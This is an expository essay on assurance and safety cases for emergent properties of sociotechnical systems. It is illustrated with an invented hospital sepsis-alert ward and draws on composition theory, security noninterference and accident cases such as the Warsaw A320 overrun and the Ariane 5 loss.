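# Building an assurance case for an emergent property of a sociotechnical system

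## Assurance cases, sociotechnical systems and emergent properties

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, it is called a safety case. British operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways routinely write safety cases because a regulator has to decide whether the system may run. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, held that a safety case should first assure the operator about its own system and only then satisfy the regulator, as Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) recount in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*.

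An assurance case can address properties other than safety. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, wrote its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) for any property that needs assurance, such as security or availability. The definition in the club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) covers "a system, service or organisation", so a case can also be about a hospital ward, including its staff and rota.

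In an invented example of such a ward, the hospital runs an AI tool that warns nurses when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor decides on treatment. The hospital's safety committee sets the alert threshold, the level of estimated risk at which the tool sends a warning. The vendor that built the tool updates its model from time to time, and a regulator oversees both the hospital and the vendor.

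A similar arrangement exists in England, where the DCB0129 standard requires makers of health software to manage clinical risk, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer (NHS England, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). A second standard, DCB0160, puts a separate duty on the hospital that deploys the software. Under NHS guidance, the hospital has a right to ask for the maker's safety case report, which includes the risk controls the maker has left for the hospital to carry out.

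### The parts of a case and how to draw them

Suppose the hospital starts with a modest claim, well short of safety. In words, the argument takes three lines:

- Claim: a nurse reads every sepsis alert within ten minutes of the tool raising it.
- Reasoning step: the claim holds if every alert reaches a nurse's phone within one minute and a nurse opens it within nine minutes after that.
- Evidence: last month's server log of delivery times, and the phones' log of opening times.

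The argument also depends on a context and an assumption that the three lines leave out. The context is this ward, the current version of the model and the current threshold. The assumption is that a nurse who opens an alert also reads it. The logs don't show whether this is true, and it may well be false when a nurse is clearing a screen full of warnings at the end of a shift. Last month's logs also can't establish what next month's delays will be, so a careful author would narrow the claim or write down a second assumption.

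Every assurance case has these five parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the top claim is the one the whole case is meant to support. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a claim limits both the value of a property and the uncertainty about that value. The ten-minute claim sets only the first limit, because it does not specify how sure anyone has to be.

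The reasoning step is the inference from subclaims or evidence to a higher claim. Adler and Klaes (2022), who propose assurance cases for auditing autonomous machinery in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, write that the higher claim holds if the subclaims and the related assumptions hold. A great deal can depend on the assumptions. In one of the club's own teaching examples, a step infers safety from the elimination of all hazards, on the assumption that all credible hazards have been identified. For a real system, most of the difficulty is in justifying that assumption.

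The scheme is based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of everyday argument. Toulmin distinguished the claim, the grounds (the facts offered for it), the warrant (the general way of reasoning from those facts to the claim) and the backing (the reasons for accepting the warrant). *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, traces this history. The safety consultancy Adelard, where all three worked, kept Toulmin's claims, renamed the grounds "evidence" and merged warrant and backing into "argument". The resulting notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The other common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), came from the University of York in the early 1990s and also draws heavily on Toulmin.

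| Part | In GSN | In CAE | In the ward example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal, a rectangle | Claim | A nurse reads every alert within ten minutes |
| Reasoning step | Strategy, a parallelogram | Argument | One minute for delivery plus nine for opening |
| Evidence | Solution, a circle | Evidence | The two logs |
| Context | A separate context box | Text inside the claim | This ward, model version and threshold |
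| Assumption | An oval marked "A" | A kind of evidence | A nurse who opens an alert reads it |

GSN and CAE differ in a way the last row doesn't show. GSN defines an assumption as a statement without support and marks it with an oval. Bishop and colleagues allow facts, subclaims and assumptions to serve as evidence, so a reader of a CAE diagram may need to open the evidence node to find out which it contains.

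The three-line argument also has to change to fit GSN, which allows a line from a strategy to a goal but not from a strategy straight to a solution. The author therefore has to add two subgoals under the parallelogram, "every alert reaches a nurse's phone within one minute" and "a nurse opens every delivered alert within nine minutes", and put one log under each. In CAE, evidence may support an argument directly, according to Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. The GSN rule adds two boxes, but it makes the author state what each log is supposed to show.

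Both notations let the author omit the reasoning step from the diagram and connect a claim directly to its subclaims. Adelard considers this acceptable where the approach is straightforward or the audience already understands it. An author who draws two subgoals under a goal in GSN is still claiming that the two together are enough to establish the goal, whether or not the diagram includes a parallelogram to explain why.

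The arrows in a GSN diagram must not form a loop, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. A context or assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it, and the author need not repeat it further down. A reader who starts halfway down can therefore easily miss a restriction stated at the top.

SCSC states explicitly that GSN documents an argument its author asserts, and that using the notation does not establish the argument's truth. A diagram does let an assessor point to a single arrow and ask why the author believes that link holds.

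### Where the practice came from

Britain's first safety cases came from the nuclear industry. In 1957 a plutonium production pile at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate followed, according to *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* in Nuclear Engineering International. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, on which the present system rests, consolidated that first Act, from 1959, with another from earlier in 1965. Under the 1965 Act, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence. Standard licence condition 23(1), cited in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case.

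Chemical plants came next, after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and an accident at Seveso in Italy in 1976 prompted a European directive. The directive led Britain in 1984 to require a written safety report from manufacturers who handled dangerous substances. Wilkinson, a safety regulator, recounts this history in *Safety Cases* (2002) and notes that the offshore oil industry stayed insulated from these changes. On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea was destroyed and 167 people died. Regulations of 1992 put some of Cullen's main recommendations into law. Each installation needed its own safety case, and from the end of November 1995 none could legally operate in British waters until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its case, as the Executive sets out in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*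 (1995).

After the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022. Regulations under the Act brought a safety case approach to fire and structural safety in occupied residential buildings in England that have at least seven storeys or are at least 18 metres tall. The government's guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, covers cladding, fire doors and load-bearing walls, but at least half of it concerns people and their arrangements, including who manages the building, how they check that contractors are competent, and how they have told residents about the evacuation plan.

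Accidents recur throughout this history, but its underlying principle came from a planned review of workplace safety that no disaster had prompted. The review, led by Lord Robens, reported in 1972 and concluded that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it. A related idea is that regulations should set goals and let operators decide how to meet them.

Wilkinson illustrates the difference between prescriptive and goal-based rules with two old British examples. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 forbade anyone to use a press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. This rule is prescriptive because it names the action, and an inspector can check whether somebody performed it. The Factories Act of 1961 required that "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", without specifying which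 parts are dangerous or what counts as secure. It sets a goal, so someone has to argue that a particular fence meets it. Judging by their dates, neither style is the modern one, and Wilkinson traces the fencing rule back to the early 1900s.

Mostly from the 1990s on, the burden of showing that the goal had been met shifted to the operator. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to identify the risks, choose the controls and demonstrate to a sceptical regulator that they suffice. The usual test is whether risks are as low as is reasonably practicable, which takes cost into account. The greater the risk, the more the operator must be ready to spend on reducing it. Operators are still bound by prescriptive rules, but in effect they write those rules themselves. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator accepts an offshore safety case, the operator commits an offence by running the platform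 in any other way.

Neither style works best everywhere. Observers widely credited the power press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson suspects that active inspectors also contributed. Bishop and colleagues seem right that compliance with accepted practice works well where conditions are stable and long experience supports the practice, while goals with explicit arguments work better where technology changes too fast for rule-writers to keep up. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six British industries and found that the move to goals sometimes confused companies, which then needed detailed guidance from the regulator. Critics have also blamed box-ticking safety cases for contributing to accidents.

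Goal-based regulation suits the sepsis tool better than prescriptive rules. A regulator could require every alert to go to two devices, and an inspector could check this in an afternoon. But there is no long record of experience to show that using two devices prevents late treatment, and the vendor may change the model next month.

### Systems that include people

A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome. Such systems vary widely. *Striving for safety*, a study of how communication and decisions affect safety, examines two cases: a nuclear power station, where the danger lies in the technology, and the fast food industry, where it is mostly workers slipping and falling. Systems engineers also count people as parts of a system. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), written by Ross, Winstead and McEvilley for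 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists humans and organisations among the possible elements of a system, along with components and infrastructure.

The boundary is harder to draw in practice than the definition suggests. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* treats a hospital's emergency department as a complex sociotechnical system and begins by defining the service. This step is needed because healthcare often lacks a clear, structured description of how a service works, and safety analysis cannot start without one. In aerospace, other standards already call for that description.

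An emergent property is a property of a whole that depends on how its parts interact and on their surroundings, so nobody can determine it by examining each part separately. Ross and colleagues hold that system properties in general arise from the elements and their individual properties, and from the relationships among the elements, the system and its environment.

Some philosophers reserve the word "emergent" for properties that no one could deduce even from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement. In engineering, an emergent property can be predictable. The time an alert waits before a nurse reads it is an emergent property of the ward, and anyone with the right figures can estimate it. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool raises 20 alerts in a twelve-hour shift and that each takes one nurse ten minutes to check. That is 200 minutes of work, a little over three hours.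 If the committee lowers the threshold and the tool raises 60 alerts, the work grows to ten hours, and alerts will queue whenever several arrive together. Estimating the wait requires information about the threshold, the patients and the staffing, so a test report on the tool alone could not provide the answer.

### Safety and reliability, trustworthiness and trust

Reliability is how consistently a thing does what its specification requires, while safety concerns what happens to people. A ward can be unsafe even when its alert tool is perfectly reliable. Suppose the committee, worried about overworked nurses, sets the alert threshold very high. For a year the tool sends every alert that its settings call for, but several patients whose estimated risk is just below the threshold deteriorate without any warning, and the doctor reaches them late.

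Bishop and colleagues argue that nobody can call a component safe in isolation, because safety depends on where and how people use it. Its maker can show at most that it "does what it says on the tin", meaning that it is accurate, timely and correct against its published specification. Even those properties affect safety only in a particular use. Bishop and colleagues suggest that timeliness might not matter for the safety of an advisory system, whereas accuracy could. The sepsis tool only advises, but its timeliness could still matter, because a late warning may be worth nothing.

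Trustworthiness also differs from trust in that it is a fact about the system, the degree to which the system deserves reliance for stated purposes. Trust is the users' belief that the system deserves that reliance. Suppose the tool catches two early cases of sepsis in its first week and the nurses come to trust it. On a Monday night the vendor installs an update that makes the model worse at spotting sepsis after surgery. On Tuesday the nurses trust the tool as much as they did on Monday, although it is now less trustworthy.

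Ross and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, and warn that people may trust something whether or not it is trustworthy. They define trustworthiness as *demonstrated* ability, so a sound system that nobody has examined is not yet trustworthy. It seems cleaner to separate trustworthiness from its demonstration, because an assurance case can then provide evidence that a system is trustworthy, and its conclusion can be wrong.

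Trust still belongs in the analysis of the ward because it partly determines what happens there. Nurses who have stopped believing the tool will leave its alerts unopened, and patients will wait longer however good the model is. Those who believe it too readily may stop looking for sepsis themselves when it shows no alerts.

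## Why evidence about each part does not establish a property of the whole

The hospital could gather good evidence about every part of its ward. The vendor can report how many cases of sepsis the tool detects, a trial can measure how often nurses act on alerts, and a log can record how quickly doctors arrive. Even if all three results are good, they do not establish that the ward treats sepsis in time. Concluding that it does would mean inferring that a system has a property because each component meets its specification.

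Evidence about each part can establish some properties of the whole. Engineers can find an aircraft's weight by adding up the weights of its components (Leveson, 2020, *Safety III*), because a seat weighs the same in the workshop as in the cabin. Nobody can predict gridlock by measuring cars one at a time, because it depends on the number of lanes, the time of day and whether drivers who remember the last jam have changed their route. According to Leveson, analysing a system part by part requires components that operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, and have no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions. It must also be enough to study interactions two at a time. She argues that complex systems do not usually meet these conditions.

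An assurance argument can manage with less, because it can let components depend on one another as long as it states the dependence. The inference is then valid under three conditions:

- The component specifications together imply the system property.
- The other components or the environment guarantee every assumption that a component relies on.
- No interaction missing from the specifications affects the property.

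Even a good test report on one component is not evidence for any of these three, because they all concern how the specifications fit together and what they leave out.

### The ward in numbers

The figures here are invented. Suppose the hospital wants at least 75% of patients who develop sepsis to receive treatment in time. The tool catches 90% of sepsis cases. In trials with few alerts, nurses act on 95% of the cases it catches, and doctors then arrive in time in 95% of those cases. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81, about six percentage points above the target.

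The tool also has a false alarm rate of 10%, which the vendor disclosed. Out of 1,000 patients on real wards, 20 have sepsis and 980 do not. The tool raises 18 true alerts and 98 false ones, so about five alerts in six are false. After a few weeks of false alerts, the nurses act on only 60% of all alerts. The share of sepsis patients treated in time falls to 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.51, or about ten of the 20, instead of the 16 the hospital expected.

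No part has failed its own test. The tool still catches 90% of cases, and the nurses would presumably still act on 95% of alerts under trial conditions. The mistake was to multiply the tool's detection rate by a response rate measured in a quiet trial, because the tool itself makes the ward noisy.

The 51% also assumes that nurses skip true and false alerts equally often. Nurses act on 60% of the 116 alerts, or about 70, which could include all 18 true ones. If experienced nurses dismissed only false alerts, the ward would treat about 86% of sepsis patients in time, better than the original estimate. The overall response rate is the same in both cases, so someone has to find out what nurses do with the true alerts on a real ward. The doctors' 95% is also in doubt, because they now receive about 70 calls, most about patients without sepsis.

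A tool that detects fewer cases could even improve the ward's overall performance. Suppose the safety committee raises the threshold, so that the tool catches only 85% of cases but its false alarm rate drops to 3%. It then produces 17 true alerts and about 29 false ones, 46 in all. If the lighter load brings the nurses back to 95%, the product is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77, which meets the target. A hospital that chose its threshold by detection rate alone would have kept the old one.

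### Contracts between the parts

Computer scientists use assume-guarantee contracts to state what components need from each other. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, define such a contract as a set of assumptions paired with a guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if it delivers the guarantee whenever its environment meets the assumptions. The environment is everything outside the component, so the nurses' environment includes the tool.

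The ward's contracts, before the committee raises the threshold, might look like this:

| Part | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Nurses record vital signs on time | Catches 90% of sepsis cases, with false alarms for at most 10% of other patients |
| Nurses | At most 50 alerts per 1,000 patients | Act on 95% of alerts |
| Doctors | Nurses call promptly, and the number of calls stays close to that in the trial | Arrive in time in 95% of cases |

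Comparing the contracts reveals the problem before the ward admits a patient. The nurses' guarantee assumes they receive at most 50 alerts, and the tool's guarantee allows 116. The specifications would imply the target if every assumption held, but nothing guarantees the nurses' assumption. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts allowed to 46, which meets that assumption.

McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian assurance company DNV, turn such contracts into an assurance case made of modules. Each component has a module containing the argument that it meets its guarantee if its assumptions hold. A separate module for each link contains the argument that one component's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. Specialists can write the component modules without learning the theory of contracts. The separation also limits the work when something changes. If the vendor's new model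 raises more alerts, the hospital has to re-examine the tool's module and the link to the nurses' assumption, but the argument about how nurses behave under a light load can stay as it is.

Contracts can also be mutual. Rushby (2011) gives the standard rule in *Composing Safe Systems*. If component A guarantees *p* assuming *q*, and component B guarantees *q* assuming *p*, then connecting them yields both *p* and *q* under certain technical conditions, without which the reasoning would be circular. Typically, both components must start in a good state, and each must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than the other has kept its own, so that neither can be the first to fail.

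On the ward, the tool may keep alerts under 50 only while nurses record vital signs on time, and the nurses may manage that only while alerts stay under 50. Both guarantees can hold for months. Then nurses miss some readings on one bad night, the tool raises more alerts because of the gaps, and the nurses fall further behind. Once both guarantees have failed, neither restores the other.

The harder problem is knowing which assumptions to write down. Rushby points out that people who develop general-purpose components without knowing about each other would need "good fortune or unusual prescience" to choose assumptions and guarantees that fit together. One remedy is to work out the weakest assumptions under which a given design does its job.

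Rushby tried this on a self-checking pair, a common safety device in which two identical processors perform the same calculation and a checker shuts the pair down if their results differ. The pair is known to be able to deliver a wrong answer if both processors fail in the same way. To find other cases, Rushby used a model checker, a program that searches a design for ways to violate a stated property, and added an assumption to rule out each one it found, ending with four. One assumption rules out a case in which both processors work perfectly. The part that distributes the input *x* corrupts it and sends *y* to one processor and *z* to the other. The calculation happens to give the same result for both, so the checker passes a wrong answer. Engineers can remove this danger by having the checker compare the inputs as well.

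That design has only a few components, and its checker is assumed to be perfect. A ward has far more components, and no program can search through everything a tired nurse might do.

### Where people and organisations break the contracts

A software component that satisfied its contract in March will still satisfy it in June if nobody has changed the component. The nurses' 95% describes how certain people behaved during a trial, but those people learn from every false alarm afterwards, and new staff arrive who never took part in the trial. A contract for nurses is therefore closer to a forecast, and the hospital has to keep checking it.

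Engineers also rarely have a description of how the people in a system fail, whereas they can at least ask a manufacturer how a pump breaks. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, observes that even technical components are often poorly documented, especially their failures, and that humans and other real-world elements add to the difficulty.

Unplanned interactions either involve unexpected behaviour along a known pathway or use a pathway nobody had considered. Alert fatigue is an example of the first kind, because everyone knew that alerts went to nurses but the nurses' response was unexpected. For the second kind, Rushby's lecture slides *Compositional Assurance* list interaction through shared resources and through "the plant", the engineer's word for whatever the system controls.

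On the ward, parts of the system can interact through the patient, who is the plant in control engineering terms, or through a shared resource, the nurse's attention. If a doctor gives a feverish patient paracetamol, the patient's temperature falls. The tool uses temperature to estimate the risk of sepsis, so it may lower its estimate and not raise an alert. The doctor has then affected the tool's output, although no cable or procedure connects them. Similarly, a new alarm for patients at risk of falling could take up the nurse's attention and slow the response to sepsis alerts, even though no sepsis contract mentions falls.

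Modern aircraft run many critical functions on the same computers, and engineers use partitioning to keep a fault in one function from spreading to another. Partitioning stops one program from writing into another's memory or monopolising the processor, so each runs as if it had its own computer. The hospital could imitate this by assigning one nurse solely to sepsis alerts. That would provide some separation, but it would cost a salary, and the hospital would probably drop this arrangement first on a short-staffed night.

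In an organisation, there may also be nobody responsible for making an assumption hold. Each risk control that a software maker leaves to the hospital is in effect an assumption in the maker's contract, and somebody at the hospital has to guarantee it. If the maker assumes a certain number of nurses per shift, the manager who sets the rota has to know. The clinical safety officer who reads the maker's safety case report may have no power over staffing. A model of who controls what can expose such gaps if it includes managers as well as machines.

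### Secure systems that leak when connected

The composition problem would remain even if exactly specified machines replaced the people. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives a short proof by counterexample. One system encrypts a message and publishes the encrypted text, while another encrypts the same message and publishes the key. Each system alone keeps the message secret, but if both use the same key, anyone who follows both channels can read the message.

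A subtler example concerns noninterference, the property that nothing privileged users do affects what ordinary users can see. Daryl McCullough extended it in the 1980s to systems that may respond to the same input in more than one way. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) defines a version in which the test starts from any possible run of the system and adds or removes secret inputs. Some other possible run must contain the altered secret inputs and look identical to ordinary users, though its secret outputs may differ.

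McCullough found two systems that each pass this test but fail it when combined. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes the example in detail. The first system accepts secret messages and sends one secret reply to each. An ordinary user can also ask it to cancel, and it eventually answers with a cancel signal. If it has replied to every secret message by then, it may also display "nothing to cancel". A user who sees this notice can't tell whether there were no secret messages or the system had answered them all. A user who doesn't see it learns nothing, because the notice is optional. The second system works the same way, except that it checks for unanswered messages when a cancel signal arrives and sends no signal of its own.

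When the two systems are connected, the first sends its secret replies and its cancel signal to the second, and the second sends its secret replies back to the first. Let *h* be the number of secret messages that have come in from outside, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the numbers of replies the first and second systems have sent.

- The first system has received *h* + *r*₂ messages and answered *r*₁, so *h* + *r*₂ − *r*₁ are waiting.
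- The second has received *r*₁ messages and answered *r*₂, so *r*₁ − *r*₂ are waiting.

The two amounts add up to *h*, so every secret message from outside leaves one message waiting that the systems pass back and forth forever. Both systems can be clear at the same moment only if *h* is zero. The example assumes that messages cross between the systems instantly. An ordinary user who sees "nothing to cancel" from both systems now knows that no privileged user has sent anything.

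McLean also calculates how much information escapes. Suppose that each system's notice, before the two are connected, appears half the time whatever the privileged users do. After the connection, both notices appear together 25% of the time if there has been no secret message, and never if there has been one. A malicious program with access to the secrets could use this difference to leak information slowly, at about a sixth of a bit per symbol, even though neither system leaks anything on its own.

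McLean identifies feedback as the cause. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. In *How and why feedback composition fails*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved that feedback between two components is the only kind of connection that can break McCullough's generalised version of noninterference. These theorems concern precisely defined event systems, so they don't carry over to people such as nurses, but Leveson also lists feedback among the things that defeat part-by-part analysis.

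Some security properties do survive composition. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) describes one, restrictiveness, which any system built by connecting restrictive systems also has. Mantel (2002) showed that composition can even help, because some security properties emerge only when the parts are combined. Each property needs its own proof, and the proofs are easy to get wrong. Zakinthinos and Lee found that McLean had mistakenly concluded that a related property survives when one system simply feeds another.

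Ordinary contracts would not have caught the leak, because they deal with properties that a single run either has or lacks, such as staying under 50 alerts. Noninterference is a property of the whole set of possible runs, since it requires certain alternative runs to exist. Removing some of a system's possible runs can therefore make the system insecure, although doing so could never break a limit on alerts. *Hypercontracts* (2021) extends the contract method to properties of sets of runs.

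### Accidents in which no component fails

Leveson argues that the same gap between parts and whole explains many real accidents. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a heavy rainstorm. The crew tried to slow the aircraft with reverse thrust, the normal method. Reverse thrust is dangerous in flight, so the software blocked it unless certain conditions indicated that the aircraft had landed. The aircraft was on the runway, but those conditions did not hold, so the software blocked reverse thrust. The aircraft failed to slow down in time and hit a small mound at the end of the runway.

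The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket is a similar case. Engineers reused the Ariane 4's inertial reference system, which tracks a vehicle's motion. The system had operated safely on the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and the system contributed to the loss of the rocket.

Leveson attributes such accidents to unsafe interactions among components that all behave as specified. Sometimes the cause is a design error, and sometimes the system is too complex for its designers to identify every dangerous interaction. She writes that making components more reliable used to be a reasonable way to make systems safer, because most accidents involved a component failure, but that this is no longer the case.

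Leveson counts a component as failed only if it departs from its specification, though someone else might reasonably say that landing-detection software has failed if it doesn't detect a landing. The choice of definition makes little difference to an assurance case, because under either one the software would have passed a test against its specification, and the test report would have been filed as evidence of safety.

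Both accidents also fit the contract scheme. The A320's software relied on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway always meets the landing conditions, and the reused unit relied on the assumption that its flight would be like an Ariane 4's. Neither assumption held in the new surroundings. A reviewer who had the right assumption in writing could have compared it with a wet runway or the new trajectory. Leveson accepts that engineers can in theory find such design errors during development, but she doubts that they will, because modern systems have too many possible states to test them all.

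### What modular arguments can still do

One response is to certify only complete systems, as American aviation nearly does. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses other components only as parts of those. Rushby supports the reasoning behind this policy in another set of slides, *Composition of Critical Properties*, because no single component can make an aeroplane safe, but one can easily make it unsafe. He adds, however, that examining everything in context is becoming "ruinously expensive, even infeasible".

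*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that separate teams usually build the components of a large system, and that the whole is too complex to analyse in one piece. On the ward, the hospital can't inspect everything that went into the vendor's model, and the vendor knows nothing about next month's rota. The argument therefore has to be divided, and the practical choice is whether to make the assumptions at the boundaries explicit. McGeorge and Glomsrud argue similarly from industrial experience, having seen undivided assurance cases for complex systems become cluttered and hard to maintain.

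Evidence about parts can also refute a claim about the whole. If the tool caught only 70% of sepsis cases, nurses and doctors acting on its alerts could not bring the ward to 75%, so the hospital could reject the tool without a ward trial.

A modular argument works better when it starts from the property of the whole. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014), for example, sets out to prove a security property of the entire system and to identify the local constraints that each component must satisfy for the proof to work. For the ward, this means starting from the 75% target. With the tool at 90% and the doctors at 95%, nurses have to act on at least 88% of true alerts. The hospital then has to measure whether they do so when they receive as many alerts as a real ward produces.

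Contracts are least able to establish that there are no unlisted interactions. According to *2.2.3 Controlling interactions between components*, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, developers of autonomous systems should have sufficient confidence that they have identified and mitigated potentially unsafe interactions. The entry lists the approaches for demonstrating this as "To be determined".

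A trial of the whole ward can reveal interactions that nobody listed, and it needn't be large if the outcome is common. If the ward met its 75% target, the chance that ten or fewer of 20 patients would receive treatment in time would be only about 1.4%. A single run of 1,000 patients would therefore have given strong evidence of the shortfall that the three separate tests missed. Rare harms are much harder to test for this way. To show with 95% confidence that the arrangement seriously harms fewer than one patient in 10,000, the hospital would have to observe about 30,000 patients without a single such case, and the vendor might well replace the model before then. For such claims, the hospital has little choice but to argue from the parts and their contracts.

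## Turning safety or trustworthiness into a claim that can be tested

Nobody can test the claim that "the sepsis tool is safe", because it is unclear what would count against it. A nurse might take it to mean that the tool misses few patients with sepsis, while the vendor might take it to mean that the software never crashes. The same month of ward records could support one reading and refute the other.

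*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes the usual definition of a safety case from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which calls for an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" for one particular use in one particular setting. A safety case must therefore specify the system, the use, the setting and what counts as acceptably safe. A claim of trustworthiness must specify more. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act on the physical world, such a claim holds only for a particular configuration, set of tasks, machine body, environment, authority structure and body of evidence. On the ward, the authority structure would include the safety committee's power to change the threshold.

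A claim that the tool meets its specification only appears to avoid these choices. Ross and colleagues warn against claims that only restate requirements, because they assume that the requirements are correct and cover what stakeholders need. The landing software of the A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw would have satisfied such a claim.

### Filling in the blanks

The claim must specify the model version and the alert threshold, since changing the threshold alone cut the number of alerts per 1,000 patients from 116 to 46. It must also define the system's boundary. Ross and colleagues call the thing under study the system of interest. Among the systems that interact with it, they distinguish enabling systems, which help to create or maintain it, from interoperating systems, which perform a function jointly with it. If the hospital draws the boundary around the software, the nurses and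 doctors are interoperating systems, and the claim cannot cover treatment. If it includes the whole sepsis response, the staff, the threshold and the rota are inside the boundary, while the vendor's development team stays outside as an enabling system.

A sensible boundary for the hospital includes everything that must work for a patient to receive treatment in time and that the hospital can change. Anything outside the boundary that the claim relies on becomes an unsupported assumption. An author who is short of evidence therefore has a motive to draw the boundary narrowly.

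The claim should also specify how the tool will be used and for which patients. Nurses could use it to supplement their own observation or to replace some of it, and a case the tool misses is much more dangerous if they have stopped looking. Evidence from adult wards doesn't cover children, whose normal heart and breathing rates are different.

Six months is a reasonable period for the claim to cover. A claim about one uneventful week would be easy to support but of little use to a regulator, and a claim with no end date would cover models that the vendor has not yet built. Six months is reasonable only if the claim lapses as soon as the model or threshold changes, so someone has to monitor both.

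Leaving a loss out of the claim can make the system worse. If late treatment is the only loss that counts, the hospital can satisfy the claim by giving antibiotics to everyone with a fever. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) mentions a power station that runs safely and reliably while polluting its surroundings. Burr and Leslie note that pollution could count as a safety matter, but that in practice the scope of "safety" tends to follow a particular field's priorities.

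A testable claim also needs to state the acceptable level of risk. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. Its engineers identified two hazards, a missed fire and an alert for a fire that doesn't exist. For missed fires, they set three absolute limits. The service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. For false alerts, they set a relative limit, requiring a rate no higher than that of the existing fire alert service, which averages 52 a month. An absolute limit can permit a decline if the old service did better, while a relative limit allows the old service's faults to continue.

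Ross and colleagues, adapting an approach from safety engineering, consider a system adequately secure if it meets a minimum tolerable level of security and is also as secure as reasonably practicable. It meets the second condition when any further gain in security would disproportionately worsen cost, schedule or performance, break a constraint, or force an unacceptable change in how people work. Both standards can rise during the system's life as its users learn more.

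### The hospital's top claim

With those choices made, "the sepsis tool is safe" might turn into the following claim. All the details are invented.

From January to June, on the hospital's adult wards, with version 4.2 of the model and the threshold that the safety committee set in December, the hospital's sepsis response is acceptably safe. This means that:

- At least 75% of patients who develop sepsis receive antibiotics within three hours of its onset, and the share is no lower than in the year before the tool arrived.
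- At most 1% of patients without sepsis receive antibiotics for it.
- The hospital has no reasonably practicable way left to reduce either harm further.

The claim is now about the hospital's response, and the tool appears only in the context. The claim is still incomplete because none of its three conditions covers delays in care caused by false alerts. For example, a patient with chest pain may wait while a nurse checks a false alert. The hospital could add a fourth condition, or at least record the omission.

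The 75% condition can fail, and the hospital can choose a pass mark before it sees any data. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 patients who stay on these wards during the six months develop sepsis. If the true rate of timely treatment were exactly 75%, chance alone would produce 161 or more timely treatments in only about 4% of such periods, so the hospital could set the pass mark at 161.

Someone also has to decide who had sepsis and when it began. If the hospital counted only the patients the tool flagged, missed cases would not affect the result. Doctors could instead review patients' notes afterwards, without knowing who had triggered an alert. The wildfire requirement similarly leaves out missed fires, because its 95% covers only those the instrument captured.

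Counts can't establish the third condition, so the hospital has to list the improvements it considered, such as a nurse assigned solely to sepsis alerts, and explain why it rejected each one. Ross and colleagues accept that adequacy in this sense is subjective and depends on context, but a reviewer can at least ask about an option missing from the list.

### Trustworthiness and the evidence for it

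Trustworthiness is harder to specify because it has no single measure. Ross and colleagues quote the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who defines a trustworthy system as one worthy of being trusted to fulfil whatever critical requirements apply to it. These might concern security, reliability, performance or survival under attack. Patients at the hospital could reasonably expect the sepsis response to be safe, keep their records secure, work about equally well for different groups, and respect their decisions about care.

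Ross and colleagues want evidence for every such expectation before anyone relies on the system. Under their principle of substantiated trustworthiness, designers treat each component as guilty until proven innocent, a phrase adapted from Rushby. They assume that the component and its neighbours will at some point misbehave, and they look for evidence that the design can handle it.

Ross and colleagues also rank the grounds for confidence. Assertion, which includes a certificate of compliance with a standard, is the weakest. Testing and analysis come next, although tests can reveal errors but never prove that there are none. Structured reasoning, such as an assurance case, ranks highest. The ranking is a little misleading, because structured reasoning has little evidence to draw on without tests. Evidence may also count against a claim, in which case nobody should rely on that part of the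 system until someone has acted on the problem.

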